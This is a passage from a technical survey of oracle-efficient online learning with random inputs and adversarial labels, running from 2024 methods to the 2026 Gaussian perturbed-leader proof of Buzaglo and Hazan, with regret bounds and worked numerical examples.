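A cover with a small log-size can still contain too many rules to be practical. For half-planes and T = 1,000, the bound on the number of rules falls from about 10^335 with the 2022 cover to about 10^68 with the new one. The direct method tracks only label patterns, which are far fewer. Half-planes produce at most t² − t + 2 patterns on t inputs.

To list the patterns, the algorithm projects the inputs onto lines in different directions and cuts each line between neighbouring points. The ranking of the projected points changes at only order t² directions, so the algorithm needs to check only one direction between each pair of consecutive changes. Since no free set has more than three inputs, it can find each cube weight by checking order t³ sets, each with at most eight corners. Round t then takes order t⁵ operations, and the whole game takes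 order T⁶.

For inputs with rational coordinates, the calculation is exact and takes a polynomial number of bit operations. It is still slow in practice, with a bound on the order of 10^18 operations for T = 1,000.

### A sigmoid class that needs the extra logarithm

The improvement does not carry over to all real-valued classes with small pseudo-dimension. Wu and colleagues had covers of log-size order log² T for classes of pseudo-dimension 1, with accuracy 1/T in every round and failure probability 1/T. The class for which Wu and Szpankowski proved this size necessary has inputs (a, b) with a > 0 and hypotheses

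f_θ(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(aθ + b))), with θ between 0 and 1.

Each f_θ applies the logistic sigmoid to aθ + b. For any input and level, whether f_θ lies above the level depends only on whether θ exceeds some threshold, so the pseudo-dimension is 1. But when a is large, predictions can vary widely over a tiny interval of θ, so one input can distinguish many values of θ.

The lower bound hides θ in a tree.

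1. Let α be the required accuracy, and choose K ≈ 1/(16α) narrow bands of predictions, separated by more than 2α. A prediction within α of the truth then identifies a single band.
2. Build a tree in which each node has an interval of θ values and an input that sends K smaller intervals inside it to the K different bands. These smaller intervals belong to the node's children.
3. Choose a random path down the tree, take θ from the interval at its end, and let D be uniform on the inputs along the path. Each input reveals the path down to its own node, but not which child comes next.
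4. Whenever an input lies deeper than all earlier ones, a rule has to predict the correct band without any information about the next child. It succeeds with probability at most 1/K.

For a very long path, the expected number of such records is close to H_T, or about 9.8 for T = 10,000. If there are R records, a rule matches the correct hypothesis throughout with probability at most K^(−R). A cover therefore needs log-size of order log T · log K, which is order log² T when α = 1/T. The extra log K factor does not arise with binary labels because each unknown choice has only two possible answers, however large T is.

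This lower bound concerns covers that are accurate in every round, and a learner may achieve low log-loss regret without such a cover. For logistic regression with unrestricted parameters, Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy showed that a learner that receives all inputs in advance can achieve regret of order q log T, where q is the number of parameters. Wu and Szpankowski leave open whether a learner can match this when the inputs arrive one at a time from an unknown distribution.

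## 2024 to early 2026: optimisation oracles when the input distribution is unknown

At the start of 2024, known algorithms for the hybrid setting could be both efficient and nearly optimal in regret only if the learner could sample from D. EStochAd and the later covers need no samples but have to track up to about T^d hypotheses, while the relaxation method is oracle-efficient but draws simulated future inputs from D. Wu and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that extra inputs can be expensive, as with medical data, and that the distribution is sometimes unknown. They gave the first oracle-efficient method for a distribution-blind learner.

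### Past inputs as imagined future ones

The learner can use the inputs it has already seen as a substitute for D. Suppose it has N past inputs and is about to play a block of M rounds, with M at most N/2. In round j of the block, it runs the relaxation method with M − j imagined inputs, drawn at random without replacement from the past ones. The potential includes only the losses from the current block. A binary class with absolute loss again needs two ERM calls per round. For other convex losses with Lipschitz constant L, the learner needs on the order of L√M · log M calls to compute each prediction accurately enough.

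### How an adaptive adversary breaks the exchange

When the learner can sample from D, the proof relies on swapping the real input for an imagined one with the same distribution, which leaves the potential unchanged on average. When D is unknown, the imagined input comes from a list of N known points instead. If D is continuous, a fresh input is almost surely not on that list, however long the list is.

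This need not matter, because the proof only has to compare averages of one function. In round j, let f(x) be the value inside the potential when one imagined input is x and the other imagined inputs, the signs and the labels so far are fixed. The swap changes the potential by the difference between the average of f(x) over D and its average over the past inputs that the learner has not already used as imagined ones.

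If f does not depend on those unused inputs, the difference is zero on average. Drawing without replacement keeps the other imagined inputs from making f depend on the unused ones. The labels can still do so, because an adaptive adversary has seen all N past inputs and f depends on which hypotheses fit its labels well.

When the sign is positive, f(x) is highest wherever at least one of the best-fitting hypotheses predicts 1, so the region where f is high is a union of hypotheses. If the hypotheses are intervals on [0,1], a union of short ones can cover almost all of [0,1] and still miss every past input. If the labels made those short intervals the best-fitting hypotheses, f would be high at nearly every fresh input and low at every past one.

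The adversary's choice is limited, however, because it has assigned only j labels in the block. With binary labels there are 2^j possible sequences, and each gives one function f. For a single sequence fixed in advance, the two averages typically differ by order 1/√N. A union bound over all 2^j sequences raises this to order √(j/N). Wu and colleagues call the resulting weaker version of the relaxation inequality approx-admissibility. Summing over the block, the learner's regret is of order

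√(dM) + √(M³/N),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret with access to D, and the second is the price of using past inputs instead.

### Epochs that grow slowly

The second term falls to order √M only when N is at least of order M². EStochAd's doubling epochs are much too long for this because they make N about equal to M. The second term would then be of order M, which is no better than the trivial bound.

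Wu and colleagues therefore let epoch n last about n rounds. By then the learner has seen about n²/2 inputs, and for fixed d both terms are of order √n. A game of T rounds contains about √(2T) epochs, so the total regret is of order T^(3/4). With the other factors included, the bound for a binary class is of order

L√(d log(LT)) · T^(3/4).

For T = 10,000 there are about 141 epochs, and in the last one the learner uses almost 10,000 past inputs to plan about 141 rounds. With d = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 1,000, compared with 100 for a learner that can sample from D. The learner makes 20,000 ERM calls regardless of the VC dimension, whereas the number of weight updates in EStochAd grows like T^(d+1).

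The union bound is loose for some classes because it does not account for similarities between the functions f produced by different label sequences. For example, a union or intersection of thresholds is itself a threshold, apart from a possible change at the endpoint. The functions f are therefore simple, and the regret added by using past inputs drops to order M/√N per block. Epochs that grow by a factor of 1.5 are then short enough to give total regret of order √T.

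For thresholds, this removes the factor √(log T) from EStochAd's bound, so a learner that doesn't know the distribution and faces an adaptive adversary can match the rate for a known distribution up to a constant. For intervals of length at least γ, unions have VC dimension of order 1/γ, so the regret bound is of order √(T/γ). The bound grows as γ shrinks because unions of shorter intervals can avoid more of the past inputs.

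Smooth hypotheses also limit the adversary. Suppose the inputs are points in a k-dimensional unit cube, and the values of each hypothesis at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between them. Then a hypothesis cannot be high at a fresh input and much lower at a nearby past input. For this class and absolute loss, Wu and colleagues obtain regret of order T^max(1/2, (k−1)/k), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

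### Oblivious adversaries and real-valued classes

An oblivious adversary fixes its labelling functions before any input arrives, so they cannot depend on the unused past inputs. Replacing a real input with an imagined one then adds no regret on average, and doubling epochs work again. The regret for a binary class is of order √(dT), the same as when the distribution is known. Wu and colleagues note that their argument extends to adversaries whose labels depend only on a limited number of recent inputs.

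For real-valued classes, the rate depends on the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the pseudo-dimension in which hypotheses must lie at least α above or below each level. Nondecreasing functions from [0,1] to [0,1] have dimension about 1/(2α), because each level must be at least 2α higher than the previous one.

If the dimension is of order α^(−p), the 2024 theorem gives regret of order

T^max(3/4, (p+1)/(p+2)),

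up to logarithmic factors. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues give the exponent simply as (p+1)/(p+2), which agrees with the theorem only for p ≥ 2. For nondecreasing functions, where p = 1, the shorter formula would promise T^(2/3), and as p approaches 0 it would approach √T. The epoch argument never gives a rate better than T^(3/4), because the Rademacher complexity it uses, which is not divided by T, is taken to be at least of order √T.

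The shorter formula is correct for covers, which are slow to use. A cover of accuracy α adds αT to the regret, and running exponential weights on its members adds about √(T·α^(−p)). These two terms are equal when α = T^(−1/(p+2)), which gives regret of about T^((p+1)/(p+2)) for every p > 0. For p ≥ 2, the efficient method therefore matched the best bound then known for an unknown distribution and an adaptive adversary.

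The table gives the exponent of T in each regret bound, ignoring logarithms.

| p | Oblivious adversary, oracle | Adaptive adversary, oracle | Adaptive adversary, cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | close to 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

### Distributions that change at unknown times

Suppose the input distribution changes at most K times. A learner that knew when the changes happened could restart the algorithm at each change and get regret of order T^(3/4)·K^(1/4). Without knowing the change times, it could run one copy for every possible set of them and combine the copies with exponential weights, but there are about T^K such sets.

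Wu and colleagues instead restart at fixed intervals of B rounds. An interval without a change has regret of order B^(3/4), so all such intervals together contribute about T/B^(1/4). At most K intervals contain a change, and each has regret at most B, so together they contribute at most KB. The two totals are equal when B = (T/K)^(4/5), which gives regret of order T^(4/5)·K^(1/5) for fixed d.

With K = 10 and T = 10,000, each interval lasts about 250 rounds and the bound is about 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing the change times would reduce it to about 1,800, while the slow cover-based method has a bound of order √(KT), or 316. The cover-based bound depends on the number of distributions, not the number of changes, so it still applies with K = 2 if the inputs alternate between two distributions every round. Restarting at fixed intervals gives no useful bound in that case.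 The later Gaussian perturbed leader avoids this problem because its bound also depends on the number of distributions.

### Restricting the adversary to known labelling functions

After the 2024 paper, there were slow methods with nearly optimal regret and efficient methods with higher regret. A 2026 algorithm by Okoroafor and colleagues is efficient and achieves a square-root rate in a more structured problem, where the adversary must choose each round's labelling function r_t from a fixed class R that the learner knows. The adversary may still choose a different function every round, so even if R = H, there may be no single hypothesis that fits all the labels.

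The learner also sees the whole function r_t after round t, which the algorithm needs. In the phone example, the company would have to learn how every earlier customer would respond to today's offer. Ordinary sales data show only how today's customer responded, so they would not be enough.

With r_t in hand, the learner can estimate the expected loss of any hypothesis from past inputs. Its surrogate loss for round t is

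ℓ̃_t(h) = (1/(t−1)) Σ_(s<t) ℓ(h(x_s), r_t(x_s)).

This evaluates r_t at inputs the adversary had seen before choosing r_t, so Proposition 1.3 does not apply. An unrestricted adversary could make the estimate worthless by choosing an r_t that behaves differently on exactly those inputs.

If R is simple enough, uniform convergence over all functions ℓ(h(x), r(x)), with h in H and r in R, rules this out. With high probability, every surrogate loss is close to the corresponding expected loss, whichever r_t the adversary picks after seeing the past inputs.

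### A regularised leader

Simply following the hypothesis with the smallest total surrogate loss would again make the learner too predictable. Okoroafor and colleagues let the learner use weighted mixtures of hypotheses and add a regulariser, a penalty that makes the chosen mixture change gradually. After round t, the learner chooses the mixture h that approximately minimises

Σ_(s=2..t) ℓ̃_s(h) + (1/η) Σ_(s≤t) h(x_s) ln(1 + h(x_s)).

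The regulariser resembles entropy, which would use h ln h. Adding 1 inside the logarithm avoids ln 0 and keeps the curvature of each term between 3/4 and 2 for all predictions from 0 to 1. The regulariser is called truncated because it includes only the inputs seen so far. These are enough because the surrogate losses so far depend only on predictions at those inputs.

With two constant hypotheses and absolute loss, a mixture is a single number p. For T = 10,000, the recommended η is about 33. After 1,000 rounds, p depends on the lead of label 1 over label 0, rising from 0 when there is no lead to 1 when the lead is about 36. Without the regulariser, p would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as label 1 took the lead.

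If the learner finds the exact minimiser each time, its regret on the surrogate losses is at most

(T ln 2)/η + (2ηL²/3)(1 + ln T).

The first term is the largest possible value of the regulariser, and the second bounds the extra loss from the learner's movements between rounds. Choosing η = √(T/ln T)/L makes the total of order L√(T log T). For L = 1 and T = 10,000, the total is about 435.

### From a curved objective to oracle calls

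A linear optimisation oracle can minimise only weighted sums of predictions, but the learner's objective is nonlinear. Okoroafor and colleagues therefore use the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of linear ones.

1. Start with any hypothesis in H as the current mixture.
2. At each past input, compute how fast the objective would change if the prediction there increased slightly.
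3. Use these slopes as weights, and call the oracle to find the hypothesis with the smallest weighted sum.
4. Move the mixture part of the way towards that hypothesis. In step k, the fraction is 2/(k + 1).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the objective is close enough to its minimum.

With absolute loss and binary labels, only the regulariser is curved. Round t then needs on the order of t/log T repetitions, so the whole game needs at most order T² oracle calls. For T = 10,000, that is up to about 10^8 calls, compared with 20,000 for the 2024 method. The algorithm also takes order T² time per round to prepare its dataset, because it evaluates each past labelling function at all the inputs that came before it.

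The paper states the same number of oracle calls for all convex losses. Its bound on the number of Frank–Wolfe steps supports that number when the loss is linear or the learner replaces it with a linear approximation. If the learner uses a curved loss directly, the same calculation gives about T^(5/2) calls.

### When the restriction helps

To obtain regret on the observed inputs, Okoroafor and colleagues first bound the expected-loss regret and then apply Proposition 1.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

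T·rad_T(ℓ∘(H×R)) + L·T·rad_T(H) + L√(T log(T/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ℓ∘(H×R) is the combined class of all functions ℓ(h(x), r(x)). The learner plays mixtures of hypotheses, but with binary labels and absolute loss this doesn't increase the complexity, because the loss of a mixture is the average loss of its members. For curved losses, the proof needs the combined class to include mixtures as well.

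When H and R are both classes of thresholds, the loss is 1 exactly when x lies between the two thresholds. The combined class consists of intervals, which have VC dimension 2, so the regret bound is of order √T up to logarithms. More generally, each loss pattern is determined by one label pattern of H and one of R, so if H and R have VC dimensions d and d′, Sauer's lemma gives a bound of order √((d + d′)T), again up to logarithms.

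If R contains every possible function, the bound is vacuous, even when H contains only the hypothesis that always predicts 0. The loss is then r(x), and r can be chosen to fit any signs on distinct inputs. For a continuous D, the combined Rademacher complexity is therefore 1/2, and the first term of the bound alone is T/2. The T^(3/4) bound of Wu and colleagues still applies.

For small d, √(d′T) is smaller than T^(3/4) as long as d′ is below √T. For example, if T = 10,000 and R consists of unions of at most k intervals, which have VC dimension 2k, the restricted-adversary bound is smaller up to about k = 50, ignoring constants and logarithms.

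The restriction need not make the problem statistically easier. If R contains only the two constant functions 0 and 1, the adversary can choose between them by a fair coin flip in each round. The labels are then independent coin flips, which force regret of T·rad_T(H) on any learner. The restriction does provide a way to reach the square-root rate with an oracle. In October 2026, Buzaglo and Hazan reached this rate, up to logarithms, without restricting the labels.

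Okoroafor and colleagues consider the mutual VC dimension, the size of the largest set that both classes shatter, as a possible measure of the restricted problem's difficulty. Hu and Peale introduced it in 2023 for a problem with one fixed labelling function from a known class. It is not enough when the function can change every round, as the coin-flip example shows. Two constants cannot shatter more than one input, so the mutual dimension is at most 1, but for some distributions the forced regret is still of order √(dT).

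### Zero-sum games with random events

The strong feedback that the 2026 algorithm needs is more natural in a game, where a player may be able to see the opponent's whole strategy. Lazaric and Munos had already applied the hybrid setting to two-player games in 2012. In each round, nature draws an event x, such as a deal of cards, from a fixed distribution. Each player has chosen a strategy that maps every event to an action, and the payoffs depend on both actions and on x.

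If the game is zero-sum and both players run EStochAd, each player's average loss provably converges to the value of the game, which is the expected loss that a player can guarantee by playing optimally.

1. Player A's average regret goes to zero, so A does about as well as the best fixed strategy against the actions B actually took.
2. For every strategy of A at once, the average observed loss is close to the average expected loss against the strategies B used.
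3. Some strategy of A has expected loss no greater than the value of the game against the mixture of strategies B used.

In the limit, player A's average loss is therefore at most the value of the game. The same argument for B gives the opposite inequality, because A's loss is B's gain. So the frequencies with which the players use their strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Lazaric and Munos's example, with K actions and strategies of Natarajan dimension d, the error after T rounds is of order √(d log(TK²)/T).

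Step 2 uses a union bound over the label patterns on the sampled inputs. This bound alone is not sufficient, because the patterns depend on those inputs. For two actions, Proposition 1.3 supplies the missing step.

EStochAd is slow for large strategy classes, and an oracle does not help in every game. Hazan and Koren showed that no oracle-efficient algorithm can find approximate equilibria of arbitrary zero-sum games. The 2026 corollary of Okoroafor and colleagues avoids this impossibility result by assuming a payoff u(h(x), r(x)) that is convex in h(x) and concave in r(x). The strategies h and r can be complicated, but they affect the payoff at each event x only through the two numbers h(x) and r(x).

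For example, suppose that x describes a parcel, an inspector opens it with probability h(x), and a smuggler uses such a parcel with probability r(x). If an inspection costs c and a missed smuggled parcel costs 1, the inspector's expected loss is

c·h(x) + r(x)(1 − h(x)).

This is linear in each player's probability, so it satisfies both conditions.

The algorithm takes m samples from D and runs the hybrid learner for m rounds against an opponent that makes approximate best replies. Let h̄ and r̄ be the averages of the two players' strategies. If the average expected-loss regret is at most ε₁ and the best replies are within ε₂ of optimal on average, then

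max over r of E[u(h̄(x), r(x))] ≤ (1/m) Σ_t E[u(h_t(x), r_t(x))] + ε₂ ≤ min over h of E[u(h(x), r̄(x))] + ε₁ + ε₂.

The first inequality follows from convexity and the near-optimality of the replies, and the second from the regret bound and concavity. So neither player can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by deviating from (h̄, r̄).

The total error is of order rad_m(F) + L√(log m/m), up to logarithmic factors, where F is the class of all payoff functions u(h(x), r(x)). If each parcel has a single risk score and both players use mixtures of thresholds on it, the larger term is √(log m/m), which is about 0.03 for 10,000 parcels, ignoring constants. Unlike the 2012 theorem, the corollary gives an efficient algorithm, but it applies only to payoffs of the form u(h(x), r(x)).

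### One predictor for many losses

In the problems so far, the learner knows which loss it has to minimise. In omniprediction, it forecasts a probability p(x) that the label is 1, and users choose actions according to their own losses. For example, a phone company that loses 5 for each buyer it fails to contact and 1 for each wasted contact should contact customers whose probability of buying is above 1/6. A company that loses the same amount from either error should use a cutoff of 1/2. An omnipredictor lets each company do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in H for its own loss, without training a separate model.

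The online algorithm in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) combines a calibrator with a weak agnostic learner. The calibrator keeps forecasts close to observed frequencies, so that about 30 per cent of labels are 1 when the forecast is 0.3. The weak agnostic learner searches for functions that correlate with the remaining forecast errors.

We can show why these two properties are enough by writing the loss of an action a as ℓ(a, 0) + yΔℓ(a), where Δℓ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0), and then considering hypothetical labels drawn according to the forecasts.

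1. A user's action depends only on the forecast, so calibration makes its average loss nearly the same for real and imagined labels.
2. For imagined labels, the user's action is the best possible one, so it does at least as well as any h in H.
3. The loss of h changes little between real and imagined labels if the forecast errors y − p(x) are nearly uncorrelated with Δℓ(h(x)). The weak learner has to ensure this for every hypothesis and every loss in the chosen family.

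For adversarial inputs, the 2025 paper shows that a suitable forecaster exists if the functions Δℓ(h(x)) have bounded sequential Rademacher complexity. Thresholds fail this condition for ordinary classification losses, because the adversary can keep bisecting the interval of possible thresholds.

Random inputs should make the weak learner's task easier. The weak learner has to compete with the best function in a class when the inputs are i.i.d. and the forecast errors are arbitrary, which is a hybrid problem with a linear loss. The 2024 method of Wu and colleagues applies to such losses and needs only the labels, so in principle it could serve as the weak learner for thresholds, with regret of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors.

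## Autumn 2026: a perturbed-leader method reaches the square-root rate

In the summer of 2026, no efficient method was known that achieved regret of order √T against unrestricted adaptive labels when the learner could not sample from D. The best oracle-efficient bound was T^(3/4), from Wu and colleagues. They had identified the adaptive adversary as the main obstacle and asked whether a perturbed-leader method could work with an unknown distribution. In October, Buzaglo and Hazan proved that it can. Their method makes one oracle call per round and has expected regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms. This result answers the efficiency question that Lazaric and Munos posed in 2012.

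### The algorithm

In round t, the learner takes three steps.

1. For every past input x_s, it draws a standard Gaussian number G_s. It discards these numbers after the round and draws new ones in the next.
2. It calls the oracle to find the hypothesis h_t that minimises Σ_(s<t) [ℓ_s(h(x_s)) − λG_s h(x_s)].
3. It predicts h_t(x_t) and then sees the loss function ℓ_t.

The noise scale is λ = 4√(ln T), or about 12.1 for T = 10,000. Because h(x_s) is 0 or 1, step 2 is equivalent to minimising Σ w_s h(x_s) with weights w_s = ℓ_s(1) − ℓ_s(0) − λG_s. An ERM oracle that accepts fractional labels can do this in one call. Over 10,000 rounds the learner makes 10,000 calls and draws about 50 million Gaussian numbers, but it needs no inputs beyond those it has already seen.

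For a class of N hypotheses, the expected regret is at most of order

√(T ln N) · ln² T,

and for a class of VC dimension d, with d between 1 and T, it is at most of order

√(dT ln(1 + T/d)) · ln² T.

Both bounds hold for every D. The adversary may know the algorithm, the current input and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the noise the learner is about to draw. For some classes, every learner has regret of order at least √(dT), so in general only the logarithmic factors could still be improved.

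### Noise on inputs instead of hypotheses

The classical perturbed-leader method draws a separate random number for each of N experts. If this noise is large, the leading expert is usually well ahead of the others, so one more loss between 0 and 1 rarely changes the leader.

With noise on inputs, the learner draws only t − 1 numbers, however large the class is. Each hypothesis receives the total noise on the inputs it labels 1, and the oracle handles those totals without listing the hypotheses. The totals are strongly correlated. Two hypotheses that differ on m past inputs have noise totals that differ by about λ√m, and two that agree on all past inputs have identical totals and losses. No amount of this noise can break the tie between such a pair, even though they may disagree on x_t.

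An adversary that chose the inputs could exploit this in every round by placing x_t between two tied thresholds, as in bisection. With random inputs, the proof has to show that x_t rarely falls where tied or nearly tied hypotheses disagree.

### A disagreement region for thresholds

The perturbed score of a hypothesis h is λΣ G_s h(x_s) − Σ ℓ_s(h(x_s)), and the learner follows the hypothesis with the highest score. For r ≥ 0, the near-leaders are the hypotheses whose scores are within r of the highest. Their disagreement region is the set of inputs that at least two near-leaders label differently.

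Suppose T = 6, so λ is about 5.4, and the learner has seen five labelled inputs. Each input's weight is its noise plus either +1 for label 1 or −1 for label 0. Apart from a constant, a threshold's score is the total weight of the inputs it labels 1.

| Past input | Label | Noise | Weight | Score of thresholds between the previous input and this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −9 | −8 | 2 |
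| 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Thresholds above 0.9 have score 0. The leaders are the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, with score 10. For r = 5, the near-leaders also include those between 0.7 and 0.9, with score 6. The disagreement region runs from 0.3 to 0.9. No threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 is a near-leader, but the region includes that interval because a threshold at 0.4 labels inputs there 1 and a threshold at 0.8 labels them 0. If D is uniform on [0,1], a fresh input falls in the region with probability 0.6. Two of the five past inputs lie in it.

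An input x is in the region exactly when the highest score among hypotheses that predict 1 at x and the highest score among those that predict 0 differ by at most r. At x = 0.6, these scores are 10 and 6, so they differ by 4.

### From regret to disagreement

Let L_t(h) be the total loss of h over the first t rounds, and define the potential

Φ_t = E max over h in H of [ λ Σ_(s≤t) G_s h(x_s) − L_t(h) ],

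where the expectation is over the noise. The relaxation method also used a potential, but its noise sat on imagined future inputs and disappeared as the game went on. Here the noise builds up on inputs that have arrived. The potential starts at 0. At the end it is at least −min_h L_T(h), because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages and the noise averages to zero. The expected regret is therefore at most the sum, over all rounds, of the learner's expected loss plus the change in potential.

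To bound one round's contribution, let a be the leader's prediction at x_t and let γ be the gap at x_t.

1. The leader's score falls by ℓ_t(a). If a = 1, it also gains the new noise λG.
2. The best hypothesis that predicts 1 − a starts γ behind. Its score falls by ℓ_t(1 − a), and it gains λG if a = 0.
3. The new potential averages the larger of these two scores. Adding the learner's loss ℓ_t(a) cancels the leader's fall, and the leader's noise averages to zero. What remains is the average amount by which the second hypothesis overtakes the first.

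Because the noise is symmetric, this amount is

E max(λG − γ + ℓ_t(a) − ℓ_t(1 − a), 0) ≤ E max(λG − γ + 1, 0).

The right-hand side no longer contains the loss function, so the adversary's choice of loss does not affect it. For λ = 12.1, the right-hand side is about 5.4 when γ = 0 and 0.002 when γ = 40. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction at x_t, the round contributes nothing.

The scores in round t do not involve x_t. The probability that the gap is at most r is therefore the probability that a fresh input falls in the disagreement region for r. Write M_n(r) for this probability, the mass of the region after n inputs. Buzaglo and Hazan obtain

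E[R_T] ≤ 2λ + 2 Σ_(n=1..T−1) ∫_0^∞ P(G ≥ s/λ) · E[M_n(s + 1)] ds.

The Gaussian factor gives little weight to values of s much larger than λ. The rest of the proof shows that the mass shrinks like 1/√n.

### Few past inputs lie in the region

The next step is to count the past inputs in the region. With the noise on all the others held fixed, each past input x_i has a critical value c_i such that the leader predicts 1 at x_i if G_i is above c_i and 0 if it is below. The gap at x_i is λ|G_i − c_i|, so x_i lies in the region only if G_i is within r/λ of c_i.

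For small r, the probability of this is about (2r/λ)φ(c_i), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. A property of the Gaussian makes φ(c_i) equal to the average of G_i over the cases where G_i exceeds c_i, counting the other cases as zero. Those are the cases where the leader predicts 1. So, writing h for the leader, the expected number of past inputs in the region is about

(2r/λ) · E Σ_i G_i h(x_i).

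Many past inputs can lie in the region only if the leader fits the noise well. A class of N hypotheses can't do this, because the best fit to n independent Gaussians is at most √(2n ln N) on average. For general r, Buzaglo and Hazan replace G_i by the hyperbolic sine of rG_i/λ, which also has a random sign, and show that the expected number is at most

2√(n ln N) · exp(r²/(2λ²)).

For N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and r = λ, this is about 870, or 9 per cent of the past inputs. Nothing so far requires the past inputs to be random.

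### From past inputs to fresh ones

The region depends on the sample, because an adaptive adversary chooses its labels after seeing earlier inputs, and those labels affect which hypotheses lead. The share of past inputs inside the region therefore may not be a good estimate of its mass. The same dependence limited the 2024 method to a rate of T^(3/4).

Uniform convergence over all possible regions does not help either. Voitovych and colleagues point out that disagreement regions can have infinite VC dimension even when the class has VC dimension 1. An example is again the class containing the all-zero function and every function that equals 1 at exactly one point. If the near-leaders are the all-zero function and the single-point functions for all points in some set S, the disagreement region is S, which could contain almost every fresh input and none of the past ones.

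Buzaglo and Hazan solve this by finding past inputs that had no direct influence on the region. They first fix a candidate leader h and a candidate set B of k past inputs in the region. All near-leaders agree with h on the past inputs outside B.

1. Let P be the past inputs outside B where the noise opposes h's label by more than 1. At these inputs, either h predicts 0 although λG_i > 1, or h predicts 1 although λG_i < −1.
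2. A hypothesis that differed from h at an input in P would gain more from the noise there than it could lose through the loss function. So if it agrees with h outside B and P, and is at most r behind h on B, it must be a near-leader. One can therefore work out the set of near-leaders without looking at the inputs in P.
3. Because the noise is symmetric, whether an input belongs to P says nothing about its position. The inputs in P are still independent draws from D, and they can serve as a test sample. None of them lies in the region. If the region did not depend on them at all and had mass above ε, this would happen with probability at most (1 − ε)^|P|.
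4. One indirect influence remains. The adversary may have chosen the losses on B after seeing inputs in P, and these losses affect the scores. Each shifts a weight by at most 1, while the noise has scale λ. A change of measure calculates the probability as if the shifts were absent and corrects for the difference between the two Gaussian densities. The bound becomes e^(k/(2λ²)) · (1 − ε)^(|P|/2).
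5. The true leader and the true set B depend on the sample, so the proof adds up this bound over all N hypotheses and all ways of choosing k inputs out of n.

For a fixed h and λ = 12.1, about 47 per cent of the inputs outside B belong to P, so the test sample is large. The result is that, with high probability, the mass is at most of order (ln N + k ln n)/n. The factor ln n pays for not knowing which k inputs lie in the region. Inserting the bound on the expected value of k gives, for a constant C,

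E[M_n(r)] ≤ C(1 + ln n) · √(ln N/n) · exp(r²/(2λ²)).

The step from past to fresh inputs makes the proof's bound on the region's mass very loose for moderate n. With N = 1,000 and 5 per cent of 10,000 past inputs in the region, the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. With 0.5 per cent of a million past inputs in the region, it is about 27 per cent.

An infinite class has no finite list of candidate leaders, so the proof counts label patterns instead. A pattern includes labels on P, whose inputs must remain unused, but the labels outside P determine the whole pattern. Any hypothesis that agrees with the leader outside P must also agree with it on P, since otherwise its score would be higher than the leader's. Sauer's lemma then lets the proof replace ln N with 2d ln(1 + n/d).

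### Adding up the rounds

When r = s + 1, the factor exp(r²/(2λ²)) almost cancels the Gaussian tail P(G ≥ s/λ). Their product is at most ½ exp((2s + 1)/(2λ²)), which stays below a constant for s up to λ²/2. For larger s, the mass is at most 1, and the remaining tail contributes at most 2/T² per round if λ = 4√(ln T). This is why the proof needs the noise scale to grow with T.

The contribution of the round after n inputs is therefore at most of order

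λ² · (1 + ln n) · √(ln N/n), with λ² = 16 ln T.

Since Σ 1/√n is at most 2√T, the total is of order √(T ln N) · ln² T. One factor of ln T comes from λ² and the other from the unknown set B. A tighter estimate of the Gaussian tail for s > λ replaces λ² with a term of order λ ln λ, which would reduce ln² T to ln^(3/2) T · ln ln T.

With arbitrary labels, up to logarithmic factors, round t is uncertain with probability of order 1/√t, so the total number of uncertain rounds is of order √T, compared with only about 2 ln T when a true threshold generates the labels.

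### What the rate means for realistic T

The factor ln² T is about 85 for T = 10,000. The table compares the new rate with the older one, ignoring constants and the logarithms in the older bound.

| T | √T | √T · ln² T | T^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 100 | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| 10^8 | 10,000 | 3.4 million | 1 million |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
| 10^16 | 100 million | 140 billion | 1,000 billion |

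The new expression is smaller only when ln² T < T^(1/4), which happens once T exceeds about 2 × 10^11. For VC classes, both bounds have an additional factor of about √(d ln T), which hardly changes this threshold.

The constants weaken the guarantee further. Buzaglo and Hazan do not calculate C but assume it is at least 1. With C = 1 and N = 1,000, the regret bound in the last line of their proof falls below T only when T exceeds about 1.2 billion rounds. The theorem settles how fast regret has to grow, but it does not show that the new method beats the 2024 one in a game of ordinary length.

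The learner actually incurs some of the extra regret, even when H contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1. If label 1 has occurred m more times than label 0, the learner predicts 1 with probability Φ(m/(λ√(t − 1))), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Suppose the labels alternate for 7,000 rounds and are then all 1 for the last 3,000. With λ = 12.1, the learner responds slowly to the change, and its expected regret is about 440. The best possible learner for this class can keep its expected regret to about 40 for any sequence of labels. Making the noise scale grow like √(ln T) thus increases the regret for this class by a factor of order √(ln T).

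Voitovych and colleagues independently analysed the same kind of learner with the noise scale fixed at 1. Its expected regret on the labels in this example is about 70. Their general bound for i.i.d. inputs is of order d√T · ln²(2T). For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, this is smaller than Buzaglo and Hazan's bound only if d is at most 5.

The test sample in Buzaglo and Hazan's proof works because the inputs in P are independent of all the others. A smoothed adversary can make later inputs depend on earlier ones, so Voitovych and colleagues' proof compares the learner with exponential weights instead of measuring disagreement regions.

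The OpenAI model GPT Astra also contributed to Buzaglo and Hazan's proof. On September 7, 2026, Hazan asked it about random inputs with adversarial losses, and it produced a four-page note that proved a very similar result and already contained the idea of using disagreement. The note's counting argument introduced extra logarithmic factors and did not extend to VC classes. Buzaglo and Hazan developed the final proof together with the model and checked every step themselves.

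### What the oracle has to do

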